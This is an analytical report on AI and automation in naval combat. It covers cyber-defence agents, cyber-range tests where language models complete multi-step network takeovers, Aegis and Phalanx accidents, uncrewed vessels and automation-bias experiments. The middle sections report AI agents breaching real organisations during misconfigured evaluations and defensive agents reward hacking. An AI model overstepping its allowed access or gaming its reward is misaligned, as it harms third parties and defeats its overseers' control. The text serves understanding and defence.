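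The agent earned 1 point for each step on which the vehicle was driving, and another if it left the controls alone. It lost 10 points for interfering with a vehicle that was already driving. It lost 1 point for each step on which the vehicle was stationary, or 2 if it did nothing about it. It gained 50 points for reaching the goal and lost 10 for running out of time. For the simpler of its two learning methods, the team set the discount factor, γ, to 0.9. The goal was 800 steps away, so at the start the 50 points for reaching it were worth practically nothing, and the agent was in effect learning to keep the vehicle moving.

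In the team's basic simulator, the agents did better than random choice but were slow. With a 10% chance of attack, they averaged between 1,587 and 1,760 steps over three runs. The limit was 1,800 steps, so some of those runs may have failed.

The team then spent two days testing on the real vehicle. The agent's commands got through immediately and restarted the vehicle after attacks, although the vehicle lurched between accelerating and braking. Madsen and colleagues did not measure how often it completed its mission, and they assumed that something else had already detected each attack. Each attack only changed a setting that the agent could change back, so a fixed rule might have worked just as well. The test is still useful evidence that an agent trained in a crude simulator can operate real military hardware, but it provides much less evidence about whether the agent could defeat an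 enemy trying to stay hidden.

### What the simulators leave out

Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, tested five reward schemes for training software agents to defend simulated networks of up to 50 computers. Designers usually combine many small rewards and penalties, such as a penalty for each compromised computer and another for each costly repair. A much simpler scheme worked better. It gave 1 point when the attacker held no computers, took away 1 when the attacker held all of them, and otherwise gave nothing. Averaged over all network sizes, the attacker held 2.0 computers against agents trained this way and 6.2 against agents trained on the most elaborate scheme.

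Even the best agents' results depended heavily on the timing of the attack. In most simulators, attacker and defender take turns in a fixed order, which an enemy at sea would not do. With a fixed order, the simple scheme limited the attacker to an average of less than one computer in the 50-computer network. When the order was random, so that the attacker sometimes moved twice in a row, the attacker held 18.

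The simple rewards also had a drawback. In a second simulator, the attacker's target was a server that ran the organisation's operations. Agents trained to keep the whole network clean allowed far fewer serious break-ins than agents trained on the simulator's standard rewards. But the attacker disrupted the server 0.28 times per run, compared with 0.03 under the standard rewards. Bates and colleagues call this slightly elevated and consider the overall result better aligned with security. On a warship where such a server controlled the engines, the added disruption would probably outweigh the reduction in break-ins.

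In November 2025, 25 specialists from universities, companies and governments met online to discuss what makes a good training environment. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways existing environments mislead. Some give the agent what participants called "magic" observations, such as a direct statement that a computer is compromised, which no real monitoring tool can reliably provide. Attackers often follow a fixed script. Changing a password and rebuilding a server may each take one step, although in reality the first takes seconds and the second perhaps hours. IPMSRL avoids the last fault by adding delays that depend on the action and on how far the infection has progressed.

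An agent can also find ways to raise its score without defending anything, which researchers call reward hacking. Hicks and colleagues recommend checking what happens to the network as well as the score. They also report that a Dstl programme transferred an agent from a simulator to a real system with some success, but only after considerable engineering.

### Attackers on a test network

Most experiments on attack now use general-purpose language models, which can plan, write code and use ordinary software tools without training for a particular network. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests them on cyber ranges, which are networks built for practising attacks. One range, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps to take over a simulated company network, which the institute estimates would take a person about 20 hours.

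In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then succeeded in 2 of 10, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). In May a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10, according to a post by the institute quoted in ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

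Ten attempts are too few for precise comparisons. Three successes are consistent with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, and six successes with a rate of about 26% to 88%, so the newer version may not be twice as good. A small improvement at each step can also double the completion rate of such a long attack. If all 32 steps were equally difficult, a model that succeeded at 96.3% of them would finish the attack 30% of the time, and one that succeeded at 98.4% would finish it 60% of the time.

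A second range, "Cooling Tower", is more relevant to ships because it simulates an industrial control system. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes it as a seven-step scenario that neither GPT-5.5 nor the first Mythos Preview could finish. Both got stuck in the office computers that lead to the controls, so the test showed little about their ability to attack machinery. The newer Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. This is much stronger evidence of a threat to ships' engines than the company network results, although a simulated plant is very different from a warship.

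*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, reviews the public evidence. It cites some sceptics who point out that GPT-5.5 performs about as well on a range of tests. This is a good reason to doubt that Mythos is unique, but it also means that two companies have built models with these cyber capabilities.

Models have also reached real systems outside their tests. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

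### From a test network to a warship

The institute's ranges had no active defenders, no security monitoring and no penalty for setting off alarms. If defenders had a 5% chance of catching and ejecting the attacker at each step of a 32-step attack, a 60% success rate would fall to about 12%. Their actual chance of catching an attacker is uncertain, since operators often missed the test attacks that GAO reviewed. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, the institute was already building harder tests with active defences in May.

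A warship's equipment is also rarer. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about common office software, which it can probably use on a ship that runs the same products. Its training data will include much less about an enemy's combat management system. The model might work out how an unfamiliar system behaves by trying commands, but each attempt risks setting off an alarm or causing an accidental shutdown that reveals the attack.

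Finding somewhere to run the software is also a problem. In *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense*, a report on a NATO workshop, Kott, Thomas and colleagues (2018) expected advanced agents to need substantial space, power and cooling, all of which are limited on mobile platforms. Hardware has improved since, but the institute gave the models in its April tests up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) per attempt. A large warship might have room for suitable computers, but a small uncrewed boat probably would not. An attacker could run the model ashore and send its commands by satellite, but would then need a working link to their own ship as well as a way into the enemy's.

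The last difference is timing. A model that takes over a company network has still succeeded if it finishes a day late, but an attack on a ship's radar has to work while the missiles are in the air. Preferably it shouldn't take effect an hour earlier, when the crew could still restart the radar. A commander needs to know how many attacks would succeed at a specific time, and completing 6 of 10 attempts within a token limit is little help in predicting that.

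### Whether attack or defence gains more

AI probably helps attackers most when they work ashore, before any fighting. There they have time, computing power and good connections, and they can search for flaws in the commercial software that warships share with ordinary businesses. With AI they also need fewer specialists, so they could look for a separate flaw in each ship, and a navy would get less protection from running different software on different ships.

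Defenders can use the same models to search their own ships for flaws, and they have the actual equipment and its designs. An AI tester could also work for months, much longer than most human test teams get. But if a model finds a flaw in a day and the navy needs months to test the fix, faster discovery mainly helps attackers, who can use the flaw in the meantime. AI might speed up the testing too, but a faulty fix to a weapon system could be as harmful as an attack.

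Once a battle has begun, the defender seems better placed. Its agent is already aboard, has practised on a copy of the ship and can be small enough to run on modest hardware. Delaying the attack by ten minutes may be enough, even if the intruder stays in the network, because the attacker needs the effect at a particular moment. The experiments support this view only weakly, because the defending agents trained in simple simulators against scripted opponents, and the language models attacked networks that nobody defended. None of the experiments set a defending agent against an attacking language model on ship equipment.

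A defending agent also gives the attacker something new to exploit. In the invented example of the propulsion controller, an attacker could make the agent stop the engines in open water by faking a convincing alarm, without gaining access to the controller. The navy could let the agent block a connection or contain a console by itself but require an officer's approval for anything that stops the ship. Kott, Thomas and colleagues suggest a stricter separation for weapons, keeping lethal equipment physically out of the agent's reach. Waiting for an officer's approval would bring back some of the delay that the agent was supposed to remove, and an uncrewed vessel with its radio jammed could not get approval at all.

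## Automatic weapons and uncrewed vessels in naval service

Some shipboard weapons have been able to fire without waiting for an officer's approval since about 1980, when the US Navy began fitting the Phalanx gun to its ships. The first cruiser with the Aegis combat system followed in 1983. Both systems have since been through several wars and some serious accidents, so there is much better evidence about them than about cyber agents. That evidence is mostly about people and machines sharing a decision, because a person gave the order in many of the publicly known engagements.

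### How Aegis and Phalanx fire by themselves

An Aegis crew chooses how much of an engagement to automate. At the lower settings, the computer ranks the tracks and recommends a weapon, but an operator has to act before the ship fires. At the most automatic setting, called Auto-Special, Aegis fires at any track that meets the conditions the crew has entered if it calculates that a missile can reach the track, unless somebody stops it. These conditions are called doctrine, as on ships with the Ship Self-Defense System, and include a track's speed, height, distance, direction and identity. The captain approves them beforehand and decides when to activate them.

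The crew can cancel a single engagement, switch off the doctrine, or turn a key that cuts the firing circuit. The key works in hardware, so it does not depend on the software it is meant to stop.

Phalanx is much simpler. The mount carries a six-barrelled gun and its own search radar, tracking radar and computer. The computer checks whether an object is approaching, whether its speed is within set limits and whether it could hit the ship. If so, the gun fires when the object is close enough. The radar follows both the target and the outgoing bullets, and the computer corrects the aim until they meet. Phalanx does not check for the coded radio reply that friendly aircraft use to identify themselves, so the crew must keep those aircraft out of its way or stop it from firing.

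A missile travelling at 900 metres a second covers the last 1.5 kilometres in 1.7 seconds, during which a modern Phalanx, at 4,500 rounds a minute, fires about 125 rounds. That is too little time for a person to approve each target, so the crew controls the gun mainly by choosing its mode in advance. They can leave it in automatic but apply a "hold fire" command, so that it searches and tracks without shooting.

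Both systems fire according to fixed rules that people wrote, not learned models. These rules apply in the same way whether or not the information they use is correct. If one condition for firing is that the system receives no friendly reply from a track, every friendly aircraft meets that condition when the receiver is broken.

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Airbus took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. Seven minutes later the cruiser fired two missiles at it, killing all 290 people aboard. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructed those minutes from the ship's data tapes.

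The tapes show that Aegis correctly tracked the airliner, which climbed steadily, stayed inside its airway and transmitted only a civilian identification code. The crew nevertheless believed that an F-14 fighter was diving towards them.

The mistake about its identity began with equipment that was awkward to use. To read an aircraft's code, an operator placed an electronic window, called a range gate, over its position and then had to move the gate by hand as the aircraft flew. The operator had set the gate over Bandar Abbas, and atmospheric conditions were carrying signals unusually far that day. He probably picked up a military code from another aircraft at the airport. He announced an F-14, and only one officer suggested that it might be an airliner.

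The mistake about its height is harder to explain. When the airliner was less than 15 miles away, a petty officer began reporting that it was descending, although his own console showed it climbing. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, wrote that the reported descent was 1,000 feet per mile. The airliner was covering a nautical mile about every ten seconds, so reading the altitude twice, ten seconds apart, was enough to check the report. The officer advising the captain on air defence had the altitude on the console in front of him but passed on the report without checking it. The captain was concentrating on the gunboats, and the large screen he was using could not show altitude in real time.

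The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence had warned of trouble over the American holiday weekend. In the previous month, US ships had issued 150 challenges to aircraft, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. A medical team sent to assist the inquiry suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone who has settled on an explanation rejects whatever contradicts it.

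The airliner's silence also seemed hostile, but its crew may not have known that the ships were warning them. The radio warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for. The Vincennes also pointed a fire-control radar at the airliner. A fighter pilot would have noticed this, but airliners do not normally carry equipment that detects it.

Captain Will Rogers had told his headquarters that he would fire at 20 miles, but waited because the aircraft was not using its radar. He then had less than a minute to decide. Crist thought the false report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the report probably did not change the outcome and Iran bore the principal responsibility for letting an airliner fly into a gunfight.

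Crowe also wrote that Aegis had "performed as designed" and that nobody had advertised it as able to identify types of aircraft. This is a fair defence of the radar but not of the whole system, because the range gate and the screens were also part of the design. Crowe himself recommended that the large screen show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

The American military was investigating itself, and it did not have the airliner's flight recorder. One of the strongest critics was David Carlson, captain of the nearby frigate USS Sides. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes case study* reports that he thought the aircraft had not behaved like a fighter and saw the shooting as the climax of Rogers's aggressiveness. Specialists aboard the Sides recognised the aircraft's civilian code only at about the moment the Vincennes fired its missiles.

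Outsiders cannot tell whether Aegis would have fired on the airliner in full automatic mode, because the section on the ship's doctrine is blank in the public copy of the inquiry. The computer would not have mistaken a climb for a descent. But if its rules required only an unidentified aircraft approaching from Iran, it would still have fired, perhaps earlier than Rogers did.

### Two accidents with Phalanx

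Gunfire from the frigate USS Jarrett hit the battleship USS Missouri on 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War. According to the Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*, the Missouri fired chaff during an Iraqi missile attack, and the Jarrett's Phalanx gun, in automatic mode two or three miles away, "malfunctioned" and fired a burst at the chaff. The Missouri's former executive officer estimated that four rounds struck the ship. One went through a guest cabin, but nobody was hurt.

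TWZ's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* places the accident later that day, during a false alarm that began when another ship mistook smoke from an oil well for a missile launch. The department's report is about exposure to depleted uranium and does not investigate why the gun fired, so its use of "malfunctioned" is weak evidence of a fault. A fault is still plausible, because a drifting cloud of chaff should be too slow for the gun to treat as a missile. But whoever left the gun in automatic also accepted the risk that it might fire with a friendly ship nearby.

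On 4 June 1996 the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri shot down an American A-6E Intruder during an exercise in the Pacific. The aircraft was towing a target for the destroyer's Phalanx, which locked on to the aircraft instead. Both crew members ejected, and the Yūgiri rescued them. Early reports blamed a mechanical fault, according to TWZ's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*. The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996) reports that Japan's Defense Agency later blamed the gunnery officer and the captain. The order to fire had come before anyone confirmed that the aircraft was clear.

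The officers' share of the blame depends partly on the length of the tow cable. US officials said the target was about 2.5 miles behind the aircraft, but a Japanese official said 100 metres. At 340 knots, a target 2.5 miles back would follow about 23 seconds after the aircraft, which is enough time to check that the aircraft had passed. At 100 metres, the gap would be little more than half a second, and no gunnery officer could reliably time an order that precisely. If the Japanese figure was right, the exercise itself was unsafe. Later versions of Phalanx have cameras that let the crew see what the gun is aiming at, if they have time to look.

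### USS Gettysburg

On 22 December 2024 the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18 jets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed one jet after its crew had ejected. The second passed one or two plane lengths behind the other. The cruiser also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

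TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the Navy's investigation. The Houthis had attacked the carrier group with drones and cruise missiles that night, and the cruiser's crew mistook the first jet for another missile. The ship's equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had been failing intermittently for some time, and those on watch did not know it was down. Link 16, which carries the positions of friendly aircraft, had also dropped out repeatedly. A helicopter landing had forced the cruiser to reduce its radar coverage until shortly before the shooting, and the radar aircraft overhead was having radar trouble.

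The Gettysburg was in charge of the group's air defence but had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group. Its crew had not helped plan the day's air strikes. Some crew members either did not hear or ignored calls to cease fire.

The investigators concluded that the captain's decision was "neither responsible nor prudent" and that people at several levels could have prevented the accident. In a statement quoted by Janes, the Navy blamed poor joint training, a lack of cohesion and the crew's failure to challenge the decision forcefully enough, but did not mention the equipment. Yet a Navy officer told reporters that the identification problem had affected ships "across the board", and the service has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. Unlike the Vincennes crew, who misread accurate data, the Gettysburg crew also had faulty data, so better discipline might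 not have been enough.

| Accident | Who or what chose the target | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | The captain, relying on his crew's reports | People and displays; the radar was accurate |
| USS Jarrett, 1991 | Phalanx | Probably the machine; also the decision to leave it in automatic |
| Yūgiri, 1996 | Phalanx, after an order to fire | People, according to the Japanese inquiry; possibly the exercise procedure |
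| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | The captain and his crew | Equipment, procedure and people |

A person approved the shot in the deadliest of these accidents, so human approval is not enough to prevent mistakes. But the table does not show that automatic fire is safer, because it leaves out all the times when someone correctly held fire.

Failing to fire can also get sailors killed. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors while the ship's Phalanx was on standby. The Navy then told its captains that they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. The crew of the Vincennes was operating under those rules when it shot down the airliner in July 1988.

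### Defence in the Red Sea

The strongest evidence in favour of these systems comes from the fighting with the Houthis since October 2023. More than 30 American warships have taken part, and no Houthi missile or drone is publicly known to have hit one. In January 2025 the US Navy said that its ships had fired almost 400 munitions, including about 200 long-range SM-2 and SM-6 missiles and 160 shells from their main guns. The Gettysburg fired two of those missiles, about one in a hundred, at American jets. A navy and its pilots may disagree about whether the protection justifies that risk.

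Phalanx, the last-ditch gun, seldom had to fire. TWZ's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer* describes what was reportedly its first use in the campaign, in January 2024, when the destroyer USS Gravely shot down an anti-ship cruise missile with it. The gun worked, but it was worrying that the missile had got past the other defences, and the Navy did not explain why it had.

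In February 2024 the German frigate Hessen fired two missiles at an American drone that it had failed to identify, and both missed because of a technical fault. The following month, a fault kept the Danish frigate Iver Huitfeldt from launching its missiles for about half an hour during a drone attack. Its gun shot the drones down, although some of the shells exploded too early.

It is difficult to say how much automation contributed to the American success. Fast computers and radars clearly helped crews that sometimes had only seconds to respond, but the Navy has not published how often it used fully automatic modes. The Houthis also mostly attacked with a few weapons at a time. A navy with hundreds of modern missiles could launch enough at once to exhaust a ship's interceptors, and might also jam its data links. Even without such an opponent, the Gettysburg repeatedly lost its data link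 and misidentified friendly jets.

### Learned models on the bridge

Navies have begun to use learned models to watch the sea, a task in which a mistake does not immediately launch a missile. In October 2026 the US Navy ordered a system for five Arleigh Burke-class destroyers from Applied Intuition, a Californian company that also makes software for driverless vehicles. Naval Today's *Five Arleigh Burke-class destroyers to get AI vessel detection tech* (2026) explains that the Intelligent Perception System uses cameras and infrared sensors to detect, track and classify vessels. It warns the bridge crew about any on a dangerous course and shows classifications and predicted movements in the combat information centre, but it does not fire weapons.

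Warship crews need help avoiding collisions. The Harry S. Truman collided with a merchant ship on the same deployment in which the Gettysburg shot down one of its jets. A camera that can watch continuously could help a crew in crowded water, although no test results for this system are public. According to The Vanguard USA, an earlier prototype collected thousands of hours of recordings for training but did not run working AI on the ships. The Navy has not named the five destroyers. Breaking Defense, a trade publication, puts the contract at $25 million.

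A system that only labels ships can still contribute to a shooting. Aboard the Vincennes, nearly everyone in the room accepted the label "F-14". If a model labels a fishing boat as an attack craft, the officer who sees that label may be more inclined to fire, particularly because people tend to trust a computer's output. Psychologists call this automation bias. The display would be safer if it also showed the camera image and the model's confidence.

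The company plans to send recordings ashore, retrain the models and return updates to the ships by satellite while they are at sea. Frequent updates would help the models recognize new kinds of boat, but would also spread any new errors to all five destroyers, including errors planted by an attacker. The same onboard computers can run other models later, so the Navy would need to reassess the risks if it connected those computers more closely to weapons.

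### Ukraine's sea drones

Uncrewed boats have sunk warships, but mostly with a person steering them remotely. Ukraine attacked Sevastopol with explosive boats in October 2022. Ukrainian military intelligence says that in early 2024 its Magura V5 boats, each about 5.5 metres long, sank the missile corvette Ivanovets, the landing ship Tsezar Kunikov and the patrol ship Sergei Kotov. Operators ashore watched video from the boats, usually over a satellite link, and steered them into the ships' sides. Later boats carried missiles, and Ukraine says that one shot down a Russian helicopter in December 2024 and another shot down two fighters in May 2025.

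These attacks are strong evidence that a small boat can destroy a much larger ship, but they say little about autonomous combat because a boat may keep its course or follow a planned route by itself while a person finds the target and decides to attack. In October 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, presented a new version of its Sea Baby boat and said it had AI-assisted targeting to distinguish friend from enemy. The SBU did not give enough detail to tell whether the software only marks targets for an operator or can attack without one.

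The dependence of Ukraine's uncrewed boats on satellites has also caused problems. In September 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend his company's Starlink service to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. A company could therefore stop the boats from reaching their targets without jamming anything or hacking their computers. More autonomy would reduce that dependence, but it would mean letting a boat choose its own target in waters that merchant ships use.

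### Larger vessels in the American and Chinese fleets

The carrier Theodore Roosevelt left San Diego for the Middle East in late September 2026 with an uncrewed vessel in its group, a first for the US Navy. Citing an unnamed source, the Straits Times' *Carrier strike group deploys with uncrewed ship in US Navy first* (2026) identifies the vessel as the Seahawk, which is 42 metres long, weighs 145 tons, and was built by Leidos to operate for months. The carrier's personnel had already operated the Seahawk in an exercise near Hawaii that year.

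Acting Navy Secretary Hung Cao called the vessel "a force multiplier" and told an audience to imagine "having more guns out there", but this does not establish that the Seahawk carries guns. Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* (2026) notes that the Navy has disclosed neither the vessel nor its payload. An armed version is technically feasible, since another American uncrewed vessel, the Ranger, launched an SM-6 missile in a 2021 test. It is much easier for an uncrewed vessel to launch a missile on a person's command than to decide when to launch it. The Seahawk could also be useful without weapons, for example by carrying a radar ahead of the carrier.

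Shield AI, an American company, says its software directed two 28-foot boats as they searched Portsmouth harbour in England together, according to Defense Daily's *Shield AI’s Hivemind Used In Autonomous USV Teaming In U.K. Demo*. The boats combined data from radar, cameras and ship-identification broadcasts, and classified a "vessel of interest". This was the company's own surveillance demonstration, held in a friendly port with no enemy trying to deceive the boats.

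Chinese companies have displayed more types of uncrewed vessel than they have proved in service. In 2018 Yunzhou Tech released film of 56 small boats manoeuvring in formation. The state shipbuilding industry's JARI, about 15 metres long, carries a gun, missiles and torpedoes. A much larger armed trimaran, roughly 58 metres long, appeared at the Zhuhai air show in November 2024, and the military included uncrewed vessels in its Beijing parade in September 2025. These displays show serious investment but little about the vessels' software. China has not published how much of an attack its vessels could carry out on their own, and none is known to have been used in combat.

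### When the link is lost

Someone has to decide in advance what an uncrewed vessel will do if it loses contact with its operators. It might return to a safe place, wait, continue its task or keep fighting autonomously. An enemy who knows what the vessel will do can trigger that behaviour by jamming the link, which is usually easier than breaking into the vessel's computers.

If an uncrewed vessel is programmed to return home when it loses contact, an enemy could end its mission with a jammer or follow it home. A vessel that sails with a carrier would also have to find a moving ship. At 30 knots, the carrier could be anywhere within 90 nautical miles after three hours, an area of about 25,000 square nautical miles. The two would need to agree on a meeting place beforehand, which an enemy might learn from a captured vessel. False satellite-navigation signals could also lead the vessel somewhere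 else. In 2011 Iran claimed to have captured an American drone aircraft this way, although US officials blamed a malfunction.

Waiting avoids leading anyone to the carrier but leaves the vessel easier to capture. China took an American underwater drone from the sea off the Philippines in December 2016 while a US Navy ship was nearby to collect it. In August 2022 an Iranian ship began towing away an American sailing drone and released it after a US patrol ship and a helicopter arrived. Jamming played no known part in either case, but both show how easy it is to seize an uncrewed craft. A capture could also expose the encryption keys of the whole force. The SBU says its newest boats can destroy themselves to prevent this, but an enemy who feeds a boat false signs of capture can make it destroy itself.

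A vessel that continues its task after losing contact with its operators is harder to defeat by jamming, and this may be the best choice for surveying the seabed. It is more dangerous for an attack, because the operators could not cancel it if a ceasefire began or a ferry entered the target area. An enemy might even want the attack to continue if it would hit something that embarrassed the attacker.

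The greatest danger comes from a vessel that is allowed to choose its own targets once its link has failed. An enemy could then choose when to remove human control of its weapons by jamming the link. Jamming would also cut off much of the information the vessel needs to recognise friendly forces, since their positions often arrive over the same links. The Gettysburg had a trained crew aboard when it shot at its own side's jets, after problems with both its data link and its identification equipment. An uncrewed vessel with the same faults would have no crew to question the data, and an enemy could add decoys or forged ship-identification messages to draw its fire.

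The vessel also needs a time limit after which it treats a silent link as lost. In an invented example, the link drops out 20 times a day for harmless reasons, for one minute on average. If the lengths of these interruptions follow an exponential distribution, the share that lasts longer than *t* minutes is e⁻ᵗ. A vessel that waits two minutes would raise about 2.7 false alarms a day, and one that waits five minutes about one a week. Waiting ten minutes would reduce false alarms to about one in three years, but it would give an enemy ten minutes in which the operators could not intervene. Real links also suffer longer failures, such as a broken antenna, so the false-alarm rate would probably be higher.

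Forged orders are harder to deal with than a loss of contact. If an enemy obtained the keys and sent convincing orders, the vessel would detect no loss of contact, and none of its precautions would start. Requiring a second, separate code for firing would help, as long as an enemy could not get both codes by capturing a single vessel.

Navies could limit the harm from jamming by setting different rules for different functions. After losing contact, a vessel might keep navigating safely, lock its offensive weapons and use a gun only against missiles about to hit it. An enemy could still keep the vessel out of the battle for as long as the jamming lasted. For an uncrewed vessel, that would often be better than letting it pick targets with no one able to stop it.

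## Experiments on human and machine judgement in combat

A person with the authority to stop a weapon is a safeguard only if that person notices the machine's mistake and acts in time. People can fail at this by trusting the machine too much or too little. Automation bias is relying on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. It leads to errors of commission, in which someone acts on the machine's bad advice, and errors of omission, in which someone misses a threat because the machine gave no warning. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's advice despite evidence that the machine is more reliable than the alternatives.

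In 2003 three people died in two accidents with the Patriot, a land-based air-defence missile. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, blame the accidents partly on failures in its automatic tracking and identification, and partly on an established practice of defaulting to the automatic settings. Experiments can count both the machine errors that people correct and those they miss. Accidents cannot show how often people correct a machine, because a corrected mistake seldom makes the news.

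### Whether people overrule a wrong machine

Horowitz and Kahn tested 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. In each of ten rounds, participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from a partly hidden picture whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and decided at random whether the advice would be right.

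People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers about 20% of the time after receiving AI advice, compared with 25% for people with moderate experience and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know a little about AI become overconfident in it, and that they learn its limits as they gain more knowledge.

This is plausible, but the differences are modest, and changing an answer is often right. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in their five practice rounds, hardly better than guessing, so many had good reason to take advice from almost anyone.

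In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets followed wrong AI advice an estimated 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%, after adjusting for differences between the groups. The cadets also paid more attention to how well the adviser had been tested. They changed 8.5% of their answers for an extensively tested adviser and 4.6% for one still in testing, while civilians hardly distinguished between the two.

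These results are encouraging, but the reason for them is unclear. The cadets got 77% of their practice rounds right and the civilians 52%, so the cadets may have been better at recognising aircraft. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five rounds are a crude measure of skill. The cadets also took the test in 2025, three years after the civilians, and AI had become more familiar by then.

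The evidence on algorithm aversion is weaker. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of the easier rounds. This percentage appears to cover all the easier rounds with AI advice, and the advice was correct in only about half of them. That would mean participants rejected correct advice about nine times out of ten, but the count more likely includes people who kept a correct answer because the AI agreed with it. Kahn and colleagues also cite the USS Vincennes as a case of algorithm aversion, though the ship's computers had only recorded that the aircraft was climbing and had not identified it as an airliner.

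The participants risked nothing by being wrong, and they were not under pressure from a waiting captain or an incoming missile. They also judged alone, whereas an officer in a combat information centre hears what everyone else believes. The test measured only errors of commission, because participants had no chance to miss an attack that the machine had failed to report.

The advice was also wrong about half the time, far more often than a navy would tolerate. People might check more accurate equipment less carefully. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied.

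### How much to believe an alert

An accurate classifier can still produce mostly false alarms, which may make its alerts hard to judge even for an officer without any bias. In a hypothetical set of 20,000 tracks, 100 are hostile. A classifier that flags 99% of hostile tracks and 1% of harmless ones would flag 99 of the hostile tracks and 199 of the 19,900 harmless ones, so only about one in three of its 298 alerts would be correct. An operator who sees two false alarms for every real one may learn to dismiss them all, as operators in the GAO tests did with an intrusion alarm that was always red.

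Suppose the officer has 30 seconds to decide, enough for two ten-second checks and a moment to think. One check might be a radio call to the aircraft and the other a comparison of successive altitude readings. Each check confirms 95% of real threats but also wrongly identifies 10% of harmless tracks as hostile. The table shows the chance that a track is hostile after an alert alone, and after one or two checks that confirm the alert.

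| Share of all tracks that are hostile | Alert alone | Alert and one check | Alert and two checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 48% | 90% |
| 1 in 200 | 33% | 83% | 98% |
| 1 in 20 | 84% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 1 in 5 | 96% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |

On a quiet patrol, where 1 track in 200 is hostile, 20 seconds of checking turns a poor guess into a near certainty. But each check also wrongly clears 5% of real attackers, so an officer who fires only when both checks indicate that a track is hostile would dismiss about 10 of the 99 hostile tracks that the classifier caught.

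In a mass attack, where one track in five is hostile, 96% of alerts are correct, and checking them mostly gives the missiles time to arrive. An officer should therefore let the machine fire during a mass attack but doubt its alerts when hostile tracks are rare. Judging which situation the ship is in may be harder than judging a single track, and a crew that expects an attack will probably overestimate the share of hostile tracks. The fast sea-skimming missile in the earlier calculation leaves only 31 seconds between detection and impact, barely enough for one check.

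The calculation assumes that the checks are independent of the classifier and of each other. An intruder who alters the ship's tactical picture can remove that independence. If false altitude data make an airliner appear to dive towards the ship, the classifier flags it, and an officer who compares successive altitudes sees the same dive. Careful checking then makes the officer more confident in the mistake. If the intruder instead deletes a real missile from the picture, the officer gets no alert to question.

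The officer can catch such an attack only with information that hasn't passed through the corrupted system, which might come from a lookout, a camera with its own screen or a voice call to another ship. Checking these sources takes time, and an officer who has no reason to doubt the display may not think to do it.

### Where machines help

Software can give officers more time for such checks by taking over routine work. Kahn and colleagues cite the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources to help the US military identify targets. Using this system, 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps performed comparably to an Iraq War targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. Even if the comparison is fair, it is better evidence of reduced staffing than of how many targets were correct. A commander could also use the saved time to approve more targets instead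 of examining each one more carefully. Maven's work is also closer to planning an attack than to shooting down an incoming missile.

A machine can also help a person who is struggling. Horowitz and Kahn looked at participants who had done poorly in practice and then changed an answer on the AI's advice. About half of these changes corrected a wrong answer among participants who knew little about AI, compared with nearly 70% among those with the most AI experience. The AI was right only about half the time, so people who understood AI were apparently able to pick out some of the good advice. A more accurate AI should help more, as long as people keep checking its advice.

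Fixed rules may also make a crew's decisions more consistent over a long watch, because a tired or frightened officer may not judge the last track by the same standard as the first.

### Escalation at machine speed

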